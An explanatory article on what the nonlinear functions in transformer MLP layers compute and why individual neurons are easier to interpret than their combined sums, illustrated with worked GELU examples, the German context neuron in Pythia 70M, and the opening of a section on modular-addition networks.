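# What the nonlinearities in transformer MLP layers compute, and why single neurons are easier to read than their combinations

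## What an MLP layer computes and why one neuron is easier to describe than a sum

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks before it predicts the next token. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which works on each position separately. The MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original size. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons. Many papers call the MLP layer a feed-forward network.

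Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the steps by which a trained network's weights produce its outputs. MLP layers are among the hardest things to explain this way. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) left them out of the small transformers they analyzed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, partly because they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far". Researchers have since explained a few MLP computations at the level of individual neurons. They can also describe some individual neurons in a phrase. For example, one neuron in the small language model Pythia 70M responds to German text. But a layer has thousands of neurons, the rest of the model receives only their weighted sum, and for most layers nobody can say what function that sum computes.

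### The layer and its formulas

At each token position, a transformer carries one vector from block to block. Elhage and colleagues call this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers say that a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output. The stream has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019.

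The MLP layer of GPT-2 computes

MLP(x) = W_out · GELU(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

where x is the residual stream after a normalization step. The matrix W_in turns the 768 numbers into 3,072, four times as many. These weighted sums are the pre-activations. The function GELU then acts on each of them separately, and W_out maps the 3,072 results back to 768 dimensions. GPT-2 Small has twelve such layers and so 36,864 neurons.

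Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined the nonlinear function as

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. They arrived at it by way of randomness. Multiply a neuron's input z by 1 with probability Φ(z) and by 0 otherwise, and GELU(z) is the average result. For strongly negative inputs the output is almost 0, and for strongly positive inputs it is almost z itself. In between, the curve dips to about −0.17 near z = −0.75 and then rises. It is a smoothed version of an older function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which has a sharp corner at zero and straight lines on both sides.

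Many newer models, the Llama family among them, use a gated layer instead:

MLP_gated(x) = W_out · (g(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x))

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each gated neuron takes two projections of the input, passes one through a nonlinear function g, and multiplies the result by the other. The layer is called GEGLU when g is GELU, and SwiGLU when g is Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), whose curve looks much like GELU's.

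Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested gated layers against the older ones in otherwise equal models. A gated layer has three matrices where the older design has two, so he cut the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count the same. The average prediction loss on held-out text was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.679 with GELU, and 1.636 with SwiGLU. He offered no explanation for the gain and jokingly attributed it "to divine benevolence". Designers chose the nonlinearity in current models because it lowered the loss, without a theory of what the layer would compute with it.

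What would happen without the nonlinear function? Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, writes out the answer for the GPT-2 layer. Remove GELU and the formula becomes W_out · (W_in · x + b_in) + b_out, which is the same as A·x + b with A = W_out · W_in and b = W_out · b_in + b_out. Two matrices with 4.7 million weights between them collapse into a single 768 × 768 matrix with about 590,000. The extra width buys nothing, because any function that the wide layer could compute, the small matrix computes too. So whatever an MLP layer in GPT-2 does beyond one matrix multiplication, it does through 3,072 applications of the same fixed curve. (A gated layer is different in this respect. Take away g and the product of two projections remains, which is still not linear; some researchers build models with exactly such bilinear layers because they are easier to analyse.)

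### One neuron: a direction and a curve

The matrix formula hides the individual neurons. To bring them out, let w_i be the input weights of neuron i (a row of W_in), b_i its bias, and v_i its output weights (a column of W_out). Then the same layer reads

MLP(x) = Σ_i v_i · g(w_i·x + b_i) + b_out

with g standing for GELU. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, defines a neuron as just this pair of weight vectors, and labels the input weights a "key" and the output weights a "value". The labels come from an influential reading of the MLP layer as a memory: the key is a pattern to match, and the value is what the layer adds to the residual stream when the match succeeds.

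A single term of this sum is simple because the neuron's activation depends on only one number, w_i·x + b_i, even though the input x has 768 dimensions. Two inputs that agree on this number produce the same activation, however much they differ in the other 767 directions. A complete description of the response therefore needs only a direction, an offset and a curve, and the curve is the same for every neuron. A gated neuron needs two directions and a surface over the plane they span.

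Simple as it is, one neuron can already do something that no matrix can. Suppose that a and b are two properties of the text, each of them either absent (0) or present (1), and that the input weights and bias produce the pre-activation 4(a + b) − 6:

| a | b | Pre-activation | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.95 |

The neuron is active only when both properties are present, so it computes a logical AND, up to an error of −0.05. A linear function cannot do this, because if it returns 0 for neither property and 0 for each property alone, it must also return 0 for both together. Which function the neuron computes depends largely on the bias. Changing the bias from −6 to −2 makes the outputs −0.05, 1.95 and 6.00 for zero, one and two properties. This is closer to a logical OR, although the neuron still distinguishes one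 property from two because GELU has no upper limit.

### The sum

Later parts of the model never receive the activation of one neuron by itself. They receive the residual stream, and they take projections of it. Let u be a direction that matters further on, for example the direction that raises the probability of the next token being "Paris". The amount that the MLP layer writes along u is

u·MLP(x) = Σ_i (u·v_i) · g(w_i·x + b_i) + u·b_out

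Each factor u·v_i is a constant set by the model's weights. The expression is a sum of 3,072 copies of the same curve, each varying along its own direction in a 768-dimensional space and multiplied by its constant, with some constants positive and others negative.

Two neurons are enough to show how little the parts reveal about the total. Take a pair with opposite input weights and no bias, so that their activations are GELU(z) and GELU(−z). If the output weights subtract one activation from the other, the result is

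GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z·Φ(z) + z·Φ(−z) = z

because Φ(z) and Φ(−z) always add up to 1. The two curves cancel and the pair passes its input on unchanged, as a matrix would. If the output weights add the activations, the result is z·(2Φ(z) − 1), a smooth version of the absolute value of z: it comes to 1.91 for both z = 2 and z = −2. The activations of the two neurons are identical in both cases, on every possible input. A researcher who recorded only the activations could not tell a pair that contributes no nonlinearity at all from a pair that computes an absolute value.

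Counting the cases is one way to see how hard it is to describe thousands of neurons together. The cases are easiest to count with ReLU, where a neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, with output equal to its pre-activation. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes the geometry. Each neuron cuts the input space in two with a flat boundary, and n neurons together cut it into many convex regions, or polytopes. Inside a region the set of active neurons does not change, so the layer is one linear map plus a constant. Crossing one boundary switches a single neuron, which adds or removes one term v_i·(w_i·x + b_i) and leaves the rest of the map unchanged. Each region can be identified by a string of zeros and ones, with one digit per neuron.

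There are 2^n such strings, so there are at most 2^n regions, as *A Tropical Approach to Neural Networks with Piecewise Linear Activations* (2018) notes. The true maximum is lower when there are more neurons than input dimensions. For instance, three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, not 2^3 = 8. In general, the maximum is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, s) for s from 0 to the input dimension d, a formula that *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) takes from a result by Zaslavsky. For a ReLU layer with the shape of GPT-2 Small's (n = 3,072 and d = 768), this lowers the bound from a 925-digit number to a 749-digit one.

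Nobody needs to examine every region, because a finite body of text reaches at most one per token, and Black and colleagues expect neighbouring regions to have similar maps and so similar meanings. Still, the regions describe a ReLU layer exactly but are useless as an explanation unless someone finds a way to group them.

GELU makes the layer's behavior smoother but no simpler. A ReLU neuron multiplies its pre-activation z by either 0 or 1, while a GELU neuron multiplies it by Φ(z), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The layer therefore blends gradually from one linear map to the next instead of jumping at a boundary, and Black and colleagues hold that their argument carries over to GELU for this reason.

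### Three neurons that multiply

The blending also allows a computation that the on/off picture would miss. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, wanted to prove that a transformer can carry out steps of linear regression on examples in its prompt. For that they needed a way to multiply two numbers that sit in the same vector, and they found one in the shape of GELU near zero:

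√(π/2) · (GELU(x + y) − GELU(x) − GELU(y)) ≈ x·y

To see why it works, expand GELU for small inputs. It begins GELU(z) = z/2 + z²/√(2π), and the next term is of order z⁴. In the combination above the linear halves cancel, since (x + y)/2 − x/2 − y/2 = 0. The squares leave (x + y)² − x² − y² = 2xy, divided by √(2π), and the factor √(π/2) in front turns this into xy. (The derivation in the paper contains a slip. It gives the quadratic term as √(2/π)·z², which is twice the correct value, but the identity at the end is right.)

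In a transformer, this takes three neurons. Their pre-activations are x + y, x and y, and their output weights along the result direction are √(π/2), −√(π/2) and −√(π/2).

| x | y | GELU(x + y) | GELU(x) | GELU(y) | Output of the three neurons | True product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1854 | 0.1159 | 0.0540 | 0.0195 | 0.02 |
| −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.0460 | −0.0841 | 0.0540 | −0.0199 | −0.02 |
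| 0.3 | 0 | 0.1854 | 0.1854 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8413 | 0.3457 | 0.3457 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.9960 | 1.9545 | 0.8413 | 0.25 | 2 |

The approximation is good for small inputs and gets the sign right. It breaks down for large inputs, where GELU(z) is nearly z and the three terms almost cancel. To avoid this, Akyürek and colleagues divide the inputs by a large number N before the nonlinearity and multiply the result by N² afterwards. With N = 10, the last row gives 1.95 instead of 0.25. This requires large output weights, which magnify any error in the activations by the same factor. The method doesn't work with ReLU, because ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) is exactly zero for positive x and y. The product comes from the curvature of GELU, and a list of which neurons are on would not show it.

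The product appears only in the sum of the three neurons' outputs, and no single neuron computes it. The x + y neuron has an activation of 0.1854 both when the product is 0.02 and when it is 0, and the other two neurons each depend on only one of the numbers. Someone who correctly described each neuron ("responds to x", "responds to y", "responds to the total of x and y") would have described an adder, or perhaps some redundant copies of the input, and missed the multiplication.

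Ablation, the usual experiment for finding out what a neuron does for the model, would not reveal the product either. In an ablation, a researcher replaces a component's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and measures what changes. For x = 0.2 and y = 0.1, the three neurons contribute 0.232, −0.145 and −0.068 to an output of 0.0195, so each contribution is between three and twelve times as large in magnitude as the output. Setting the x + y neuron to zero lowers the output from 0.02 to −0.21. The researcher would correctly learn that all three neurons matter, but would have no hint that together they compute a product.

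Akyürek and colleagues proved that weights with this behaviour exist, but they did not find these three neurons in a trained language model, and training may well produce something else. The same paper also gives a construction that makes a neuron pass its input on almost unchanged. It adds a large constant N to the neuron's pre-activation and subtracts it again after the nonlinearity, which works because GELU is nearly a straight line for large positive inputs. GELU can therefore act as a threshold, provide a squared term or pass its input through, depending on where on the curve the inputs fall. Researchers have to measure this on real text, because the input weights alone do not determine it.

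Gated neurons can multiply two values much more directly. Both GELU and Swish satisfy g(z) − g(−z) = z, so if one gated neuron computes g(x)y and another computes g(−x)y, output weights that subtract the second from the first give exactly xy.

### When a neuron has a meaning

People who say that single neurons are easy to read can mean two things. One is that a neuron's response curve is easy to plot, which is true of every neuron, even in an untrained network with random weights. The other is that the neuron responds to something a person can name, which depends entirely on the direction w_i. If w_i is a random direction in 768 dimensions, the response curve is as easy to plot as it is for the German text direction, but no one can name what the neuron responds to.

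Interpretability researchers use the word feature for a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in a vector of activations. This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider several versions and define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they concede that this is slightly circular.

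There is no reason to expect features in the residual stream to line up with its individual coordinates. One could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. This is impossible inside the MLP layer, because GELU acts on each coordinate separately and a rotation would mix the coordinates before GELU is applied. One can reorder the neurons but not blend them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture singles out the neuron directions and encourages features to align with them.

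The incentive for features to align with individual neurons is often too weak to give each neuron a single feature. A neuron that responds to one feature is monosemantic, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated ones is polysemantic. Black and colleagues show a neuron in GPT-2 Medium that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small", "lame" and "tired", and to prepositions such as "of" and "in". Polysemantic neurons are common. Elhage, Hume and colleagues write that it seems rare for a neuron in a large language model to correspond to a clean feature, whereas many neurons in the early layers of image models clearly do.

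Their explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons by giving them directions that overlap a little. A space of many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, others that share part of its direction appear slightly active too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, stresses that superposition is useful only if the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input, and the network can tolerate some interference.

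Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a very small network that had to represent five made-up features in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active all the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, an active feature produces a false reading of 0.31 on each of its neighbours, and a bias of −0.31 before the ReLU is enough to remove it. The researchers were careful about how far this generalizes to real networks.

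The nonlinearity can also separate features that superposition mixes together, as the AND neuron from earlier shows. In an image example from Black and colleagues, one polysemantic neuron responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A neuron in the next layer can detect car wheels by applying GELU(4(a + b) − 6) to their activations. A cat ear or a dumbbell alone gives −0.05, while a car wheel activates both neurons and gives 1.95. But a cat next to a dog also activates both neurons, so the detector returns 1.95 even though there is no car. The detector therefore works only if cats and dogs seldom appear together, which is what sparsity means in practice.

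So a neuron without a nameable meaning can still be part of a meaningful sum. Conversely, knowing what a neuron responds to doesn't necessarily tell us what its output is for. In the multiplication example, the neuron with pre-activation x could be monosemantic, responding to only one feature, and its job would still be to subtract a correction from another neuron's output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues mention neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. They suspect that these neurons delete information from the residual stream, which would be hard to guess from only the texts that activate them.

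### Which functions do the sums compute?

A single layer of this kind, with enough neurons, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, so we can't tell much from the formula alone about what a particular layer does. That depends on its trained weights and the inputs it receives, and finding out requires examining both.

Until recently, most research described the structure in a network's activations and paid little attention to how the weights compute it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with about thirty authors from across the field, makes this observation and adds that there is much more research on how networks represent features in superposition than on how they compute with those overlapping features. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) expresses the gap as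 an equation. It splits an MLP layer into the best linear approximation of its behaviour on real inputs, which can be computed exactly, and a remainder ρ(x), and then examines what ρ is.

For a given behaviour of a trained model, an answer would have to identify the function that the neurons compute along the relevant directions and show how their individual curves add up to it. It would also have to pass tests in which researchers ablate those neurons, or replace the layer with the proposed function and rerun the model.

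## The German neuron in Pythia 70M and the word sequences that depend on it

Pythia 70M is one of the smallest models in a family that the research group EleutherAI trained for scientific study. Its six MLP layers have 2,048 neurons each, and one of these 12,288 neurons responds to German text. Holding that neuron at its usual value for English raises the model's average loss on German by more than 10%. Part of this increase comes through later layers, which complete certain German word sequences much less well without the neuron's signal. To complete them properly, the later layers would have to combine information about the sequence and the language in a way that calls for a nonlinear function. Although the German neuron itself is easy to interpret, the researchers who found this computation did not trace it to individual neurons.

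### Finding a neuron for French

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a property of the text, such as its language. If the probe can use every neuron in a layer, a high score shows only that the layer contains the information somewhere. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited each probe to k neurons, a method they call sparse probing. They labelled passages, recorded the activations after GELU, picked k neurons, fitted a linear classifier to those neurons alone, and scored it on held-out passages. With k = 1, the probe is one neuron with a threshold, so a high score shows that this particular neuron carries the information.

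Their main score was

F1 = 2·P·R / (P + R)

For a French probe, the precision P is the share of the passages labelled French that are French, and the recall R is the share of the French passages that the probe finds. Trying every set of k neurons soon takes a lot of compute, since a layer of 2,048 neurons already has about 2.1 million pairs. A crude ranking of the neurons by how much their average activation differs between the two groups of text worked almost as well as far slower methods.

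Gurnee and colleagues probed seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than a hundred properties. Using proceedings of the European Parliament, they found a neuron in Pythia 70M that is active on French and mostly inactive on other languages. Setting it to zero raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average and barely changed the loss on other languages. They call neurons like this context neurons because they respond to a property of the whole passage rather than a particular word. Another one, in Pythia 1B, is active on the word "return" only when the surrounding text is code in the programming language Go.

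Larger models seem to rely less on any single context neuron. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has 524,288 neurons, ablating one context neuron raised the loss in its context by only 0.2%.

Gurnee and colleagues think the French neuron is monosemantic but stress that this is hard to prove. The neuron also activates on French names in text that isn't French, which fits its label loosely. If it also responded to some very rare feature, random samples of text would probably never reveal it.

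### Compound words have no neuron of their own

The results were very different for phrases such as "social security", whose meaning can't be guessed from the two words separately. The model receives the two words as separate tokens, so some layer has to detect the combination. For each of 21 such phrases, Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the phrase but not to either word in other phrases, such as "social media" or "national security".

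Many single neurons in the early layers seemed at first to detect a particular phrase, because they separated it from its near misses almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons were active on many unrelated phrases. The probe hadn't revealed this because its test data contained only the phrase and its near misses.

The phrase can still be read from several neurons together. In Pythia 1B, three neurons in one layer all respond to "social security", and each also responds to other phrases, sometimes more strongly. Those other phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so adding the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else observed. As a hypothetical example, if the phrase gives each neuron an activation of 1, the total is 3, while an unrelated phrase that gives one neuron an activation of 2 and the others 0 reaches only 2. The nonlinearity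 acts within each neuron before the activations are added, keeping the neuron inactive when only one of the two words is present.

French may have a neuron to itself, while "social security" shares neurons with other features, because of how often these features occur alongside others. Gurnee and colleagues point out that two-token phrases exclude one another. A token and its predecessor form exactly one pair, so the model never has to represent "social security" and "prime factors" at the same position, and the worst kind of interference cannot occur. Language is relevant at almost every token and combines with everything else in the text, so a noisy language signal would be harmful, perhaps enough to justify a whole neuron. This explanation is plausible and fits the contrast between the two kinds of feature, but they did not test it by changing how often features occur together.

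### One German neuron and two routes to the output

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied how the rest of the model uses a single context neuron, the German neuron L3N669. This is neuron 669 in layer 3, the fourth of six layers because numbering starts at 0. To measure its selectivity, they collected 10,000 of its activations on German and 10,000 on English, fitted a threshold to 16,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000, where it achieved an F1 score of 0.97.

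The ablation fixed the neuron at its average activation on English text instead of setting it to zero, so later layers received a value typical of English from this neuron even when the text was German. This raised the loss on German text by over 10% in the fully trained model.

A neuron's output can reach the model's prediction in two ways. It stays in the residual stream until the end, where a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. This is the direct effect. On the way, the later attention and MLP layers also read the neuron's output and change their own outputs in response, which is the indirect effect. Quirke and colleagues separated the two by running the model several times and copying activations from one run into another:

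| Run on German text | German neuron | Layers after it | Rise in loss measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ablation | English average | respond to the ablation | total effect |
| Direct effect only | English average | copied from a normal run | direct effect |
| Indirect effect only | normal | copied from the ablated run | indirect effect |

In the second row, the later layers behave as if the neuron were unchanged, so any increase in loss must come from the neuron's direct contribution to the final scores. In the third row, that direct contribution stays the same, so any increase must come through the later layers. Both effects were large, though they need not add up exactly to the total because the loss is not a linear function of the scores.

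The neuron's direct effect on the output is easy to explain because it passes through no later nonlinear layer. Multiplying the neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix gives one number per token for how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's score when active. Quirke and colleagues did this for 188 tokens that are frequent in German and 188 that are frequent in English. The neuron strongly raises the scores of the German tokens and has almost no effect on those of the English ones. So a complete description of the direct effect is that the neuron makes common German tokens more likely when the text is German.

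To find out what the indirect effect does, they searched for places in German text where the ablation hurt the prediction mainly through later layers. Many of these places were in common German trigrams, or three-token sequences. They tested each candidate after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German ones, to make sure that the model was responding to the trigram and not to the rest of the sentence. On the 189 trigrams they kept, ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss at the end of training, and most of the increase came through the indirect route. In this mechanism, which they call a contextual n-gram, later layers detect the beginning of a familiar sequence and predict its continuation, but only if the German neuron is active.

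### Where an AND would come in

"Only if" describes a logical AND of the sequence's beginning and the German signal, which a single GELU neuron with a suitable bias can compute. Since the German neuron is in layer 3, only the MLPs in layers 4 and 5 can respond to it, and they have 4,096 neurons in total.

However, the large rise in loss does not prove that those neurons compute an AND. The model's last step, the softmax, is also nonlinear. It exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum to get probabilities, so two contributions that are simply added can look as if each depended on the other. Suppose that all the other tokens together have the same weight as one token with a score of 6, and compare two hypothetical models. In the first, the sequence and the German signal each add 4 to the correct token's score. In the second, the sequence adds 4, and the German signal adds another 4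 only when the sequence is present.

| Sequence present | German signal | Score if the two add up | Score with an AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | 8 | 8 |
| yes | off | 4 | 4 |
| no | on | 4 | 0 |
| no | off | 0 | 0 |

When the sequence is present, switching off the German signal raises the loss from 0.13 to 2.13 in both models. The two models differ only when the sequence is absent, when the German signal still adds 4 to the score in the additive model but nothing in the model with the AND.

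The trigram experiment covers the first two rows. It shows that the predictions depend on the German neuron and that most of this dependence passes through later layers. It does not show whether those layers gate the sequence by language or relay an extra boost for certain German tokens regardless of what came before. For a given trigram, comparing the scores in all four conditions would distinguish these possibilities, and the activations of the later neurons in the same conditions would show where the model combines language with sequence.

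Quirke and colleagues do not give such an account. In their abstract they attribute the trigrams to "late layer neurons", but they identify none of these neurons, and they say in their discussion of related work that contextual n-grams are not aligned with the neuron basis. The detectors are therefore probably combinations of neurons, like the detectors for compound words. The indirect effect also includes the attention layers after layer 3, and the experiment does not separate their effect from that of the MLP layers. They list fully reverse-engineering context neurons, including every circuit that such a neuron takes part in, as a direction for future research.

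When Gurnee and colleagues discuss what MLP neurons might compute, they mostly assume that GELU acts as a threshold, like ReLU. They also speculate that its nearly quadratic part around zero lets the model express more complicated functions, and say that they would like to see examples. The difference doesn't matter for the German neuron's direct effect, but it would matter for the trigrams, because a threshold and a product of two signals respond differently when the German signal is weak, as it might be in a passage that mixes languages.

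### Learned early, connected late

EleutherAI saved checkpoints of the Pythia models throughout training, so Quirke and colleagues could see when each part of the circuit formed. The model learned almost all of the 189 trigrams at about the same time, around the tenth checkpoint. The German neuron became selective for German in the same period and had an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13. But until about checkpoint 30, ablating the neuron hardly affected how well the model predicted the trigrams. After that, the effect grew slowly for the rest of training.

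This is strange because the model could predict these sequences without the German neuron earlier in training. By the end, its trigram loss had barely improved, but it now depended on the neuron to predict them. Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, meaning one that forms from parts that already work separately.

The researchers speculate that the connection reduces interference. If the trigram detectors share neurons with many other detectors, unrelated text will sometimes partially activate them and add noise to the predictions. Making them depend on the German signal would keep them inactive in English text, where they can only make predictions worse. This would improve predictions on other text but not on the trigrams, which would explain why the trigram loss stayed flat. One could test this directly by removing the dependence, leaving the trigram detectors intact,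 and checking whether the loss on English text rises.

The other puzzle concerns the neurons that training discarded. At some point, 229 neurons in this small model, almost 2% of the total, distinguished German from English with an F1 above 0.85. Most of them became selective around checkpoint 10 and had lost their selectivity by checkpoint 15. Ablating them one at a time usually had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. So it is possible for a neuron to have a clear label while the model makes little use of it, or at least while other neurons can replace it. (Single ablations can't tell these apart. If ten neurons carry the same signal, removing any one of them may change nothing.)

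The German neuron went through a stage like this. At checkpoint 20 it was already highly selective, but ablating it raised the loss on German by only 0.4%, and the increase did not pass 10% until checkpoint 100. This lag between selectivity and importance may be why the full paper, *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, places the neuron's formation in the abrupt early phase, whereas a shorter abstract with the same title describes it as gradual. Quirke and colleagues warn that the abrupt phase, in which the model learned much of its English and German at once, may be a side effect of the training schedule, because it coincided with the warm-up, the initial period when the training steps grow larger.

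### Neurons chosen for being readable

The French and German neurons are limited evidence about neurons in general, because the researchers looked for neurons that match a human category. A search that picks the best German detector out of 12,288 candidates will return a readable neuron even if nearly all the others are unreadable. The trigrams were also selected. Quirke and colleagues kept sequences with a low loss before the ablation and a large increase after it, and they acknowledge that this cherry-picks the cases in which the German neuron matters. Their result therefore doesn't show what share of German trigrams depend on the German neuron.

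Labels get awkward when a neuron doesn't fit a category perfectly. While probing for passive verbs in Pythia 6.9B, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that responds to all passive verbs, but also to prepositions next to them and to some participles. Another neuron looked like a detector for ice hockey players, but when they averaged its activation over every token in the vocabulary, they found it was better described as a neuron for Canada.

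Another common way to label a neuron is to collect the texts on which it is most active and look for a theme. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can go badly wrong. BERT is an older Google model that turns sentences into vectors. They took coordinate 221 of its output and listed the sentences with the highest values in several collections of text. The top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported events. In the top sentences from novels, someone was taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each list by itself would have supported a different, confident label.

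Annotators then judged lists of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Both annotators saw a pattern in 20 of 25 lists for single coordinates and 27 of 33 lists for random directions in the vector space, but in only 4 of 29 lists of randomly selected sentences. On average, a single coordinate had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the extreme sentences in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the pattern changes with the collection.

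The "neurons" in this experiment are coordinates of BERT's final output vector, not hidden units of an MLP layer. No elementwise nonlinearity singles them out, so it isn't surprising that random directions did just as well. In early MLP layers of Pythia 1B, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found that the best individual neurons detected compound words better than the best random mixtures of neurons.

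A neuron's top examples can still mislead. One polysemantic neuron in Pythia 70M responds to "prime factors" and many unrelated phrases. In a search through 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the same fragment of German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). Anyone who read only those 20 examples would have concluded that the neuron responds to German words for beauty.

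The evidence for L3N669 is better than a list of top examples, since the F1 score covers weak and strong activations alike and the ablation shows that the model uses the neuron. But a neuron can have a high F1 score for a feature and still activate mostly on other text. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations. Ordinary text contains so few titles that even rare activations elsewhere outnumbered them. Most of the others were on section headings. The German score comes from equal amounts of German and English. Suppose that only 1% of a corpus is German and that the neuron exceeds its threshold on 97% of the German tokens and 3% of all others. Then about three quarters of the tokens above the threshold would not be German. The true figure could be much better or worse,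 and it can't be determined from a balanced test set.

### Context neurons and language features in other models

One way to depend less on the choice of texts is to work from the weights. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, did this for the first layer of GPT-2 Small, and in doing so explained where a context neuron can get its input. Six attention heads in that layer spread their attention over a wide stretch of the preceding text. What makes such heads hard to analyse is that each attention weight is divided by a total that depends on all the tokens. Gibson found that, for these heads, the total varies only moderately from text to text. He measured it once, on a single calibration text, and then treated it as a constant. The six heads' contribution to the pre-activation of neuron j becomes approximately

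Σ_i p_i · c_j(x_i)

where x_i is the token at position i, p_i is a weight that depends on the position, and c_j gives every token in the vocabulary a fixed number for this neuron. So the neuron receives a weighted tally of the words around it.

For neuron 704, the largest positive numbers belong to tokens such as "UK", "favour", "colour" and "Labour", and the largest negative ones to "color", "center", "program" and "Texas". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth English from American English. The computation up to this point can be linear, apart from the approximations. The GELU then turns a low total into an output near zero and a high total into a large output.

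The numbers cover the whole vocabulary, so they can identify a neuron even if it is inactive on the calibration text. Gibson reports finding hundreds of context-sensitive neurons this way, but he also selected neurons to which the surrounding text contributes strongly, and he fixed the current token as "the" for the analysis. His method describes what goes into a neuron but not how the model uses the result. It also relies on the first layer's input coming almost directly from the tokens. The German neuron also receives the outputs of three earlier layers, so the same tally would not fully describe it.

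Other researchers have moved away from single neurons. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* that neurons are too often polysemantic to isolate what is specific to one language. They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rewrite a vector of activations as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Their autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B have about 131,000 features per layer and read the MLP layer's output, after the output matrix has added the neurons together. A feature found there can show that the sum contains information about a language, but not how the gated neurons produced it.

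To measure how specific a feature is, they recorded how often it is active in each of 15 languages, scaled these frequencies so that they add up to 1, and computed the entropy

−Σ_k p_k · ln(p_k)

where p_k is the scaled frequency for language k. The entropy is 0 for a feature that is active in one language only and ln 15 ≈ 2.71 for one that is equally common in all of them. They also required a feature to be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the passages of some language, with no other language reaching half of its highest frequency. Of roughly two million features, 540 passed, most of them in the middle and late layers. Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on the others.

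Even these features don't always have the obvious meaning. Andrylie and colleagues had a language model describe each one from the texts that activate it. For two of the features specific to English, the descriptions don't mention English. One is about conversational fragments, filler words and dialogue, and the other is about numbers, dates and punctuation in factual writing.

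## Modular addition: a small network whose neurons are understood together

Researchers have worked out how several hundred neurons combine in a small transformer trained only on modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers a and b and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p, written (a + b) mod p. With p = 59, 40 and 30 give 11. Each neuron has a simple description, but none computes the sum. The neurons respond to the same wave at different offsets, and their weighted total approximates an integral that is largest for the right answer.

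### Numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons on addition mod 113. The network reads two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, and assigns a logit to each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized these, but it got the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed generalization is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what the network had learned by then.

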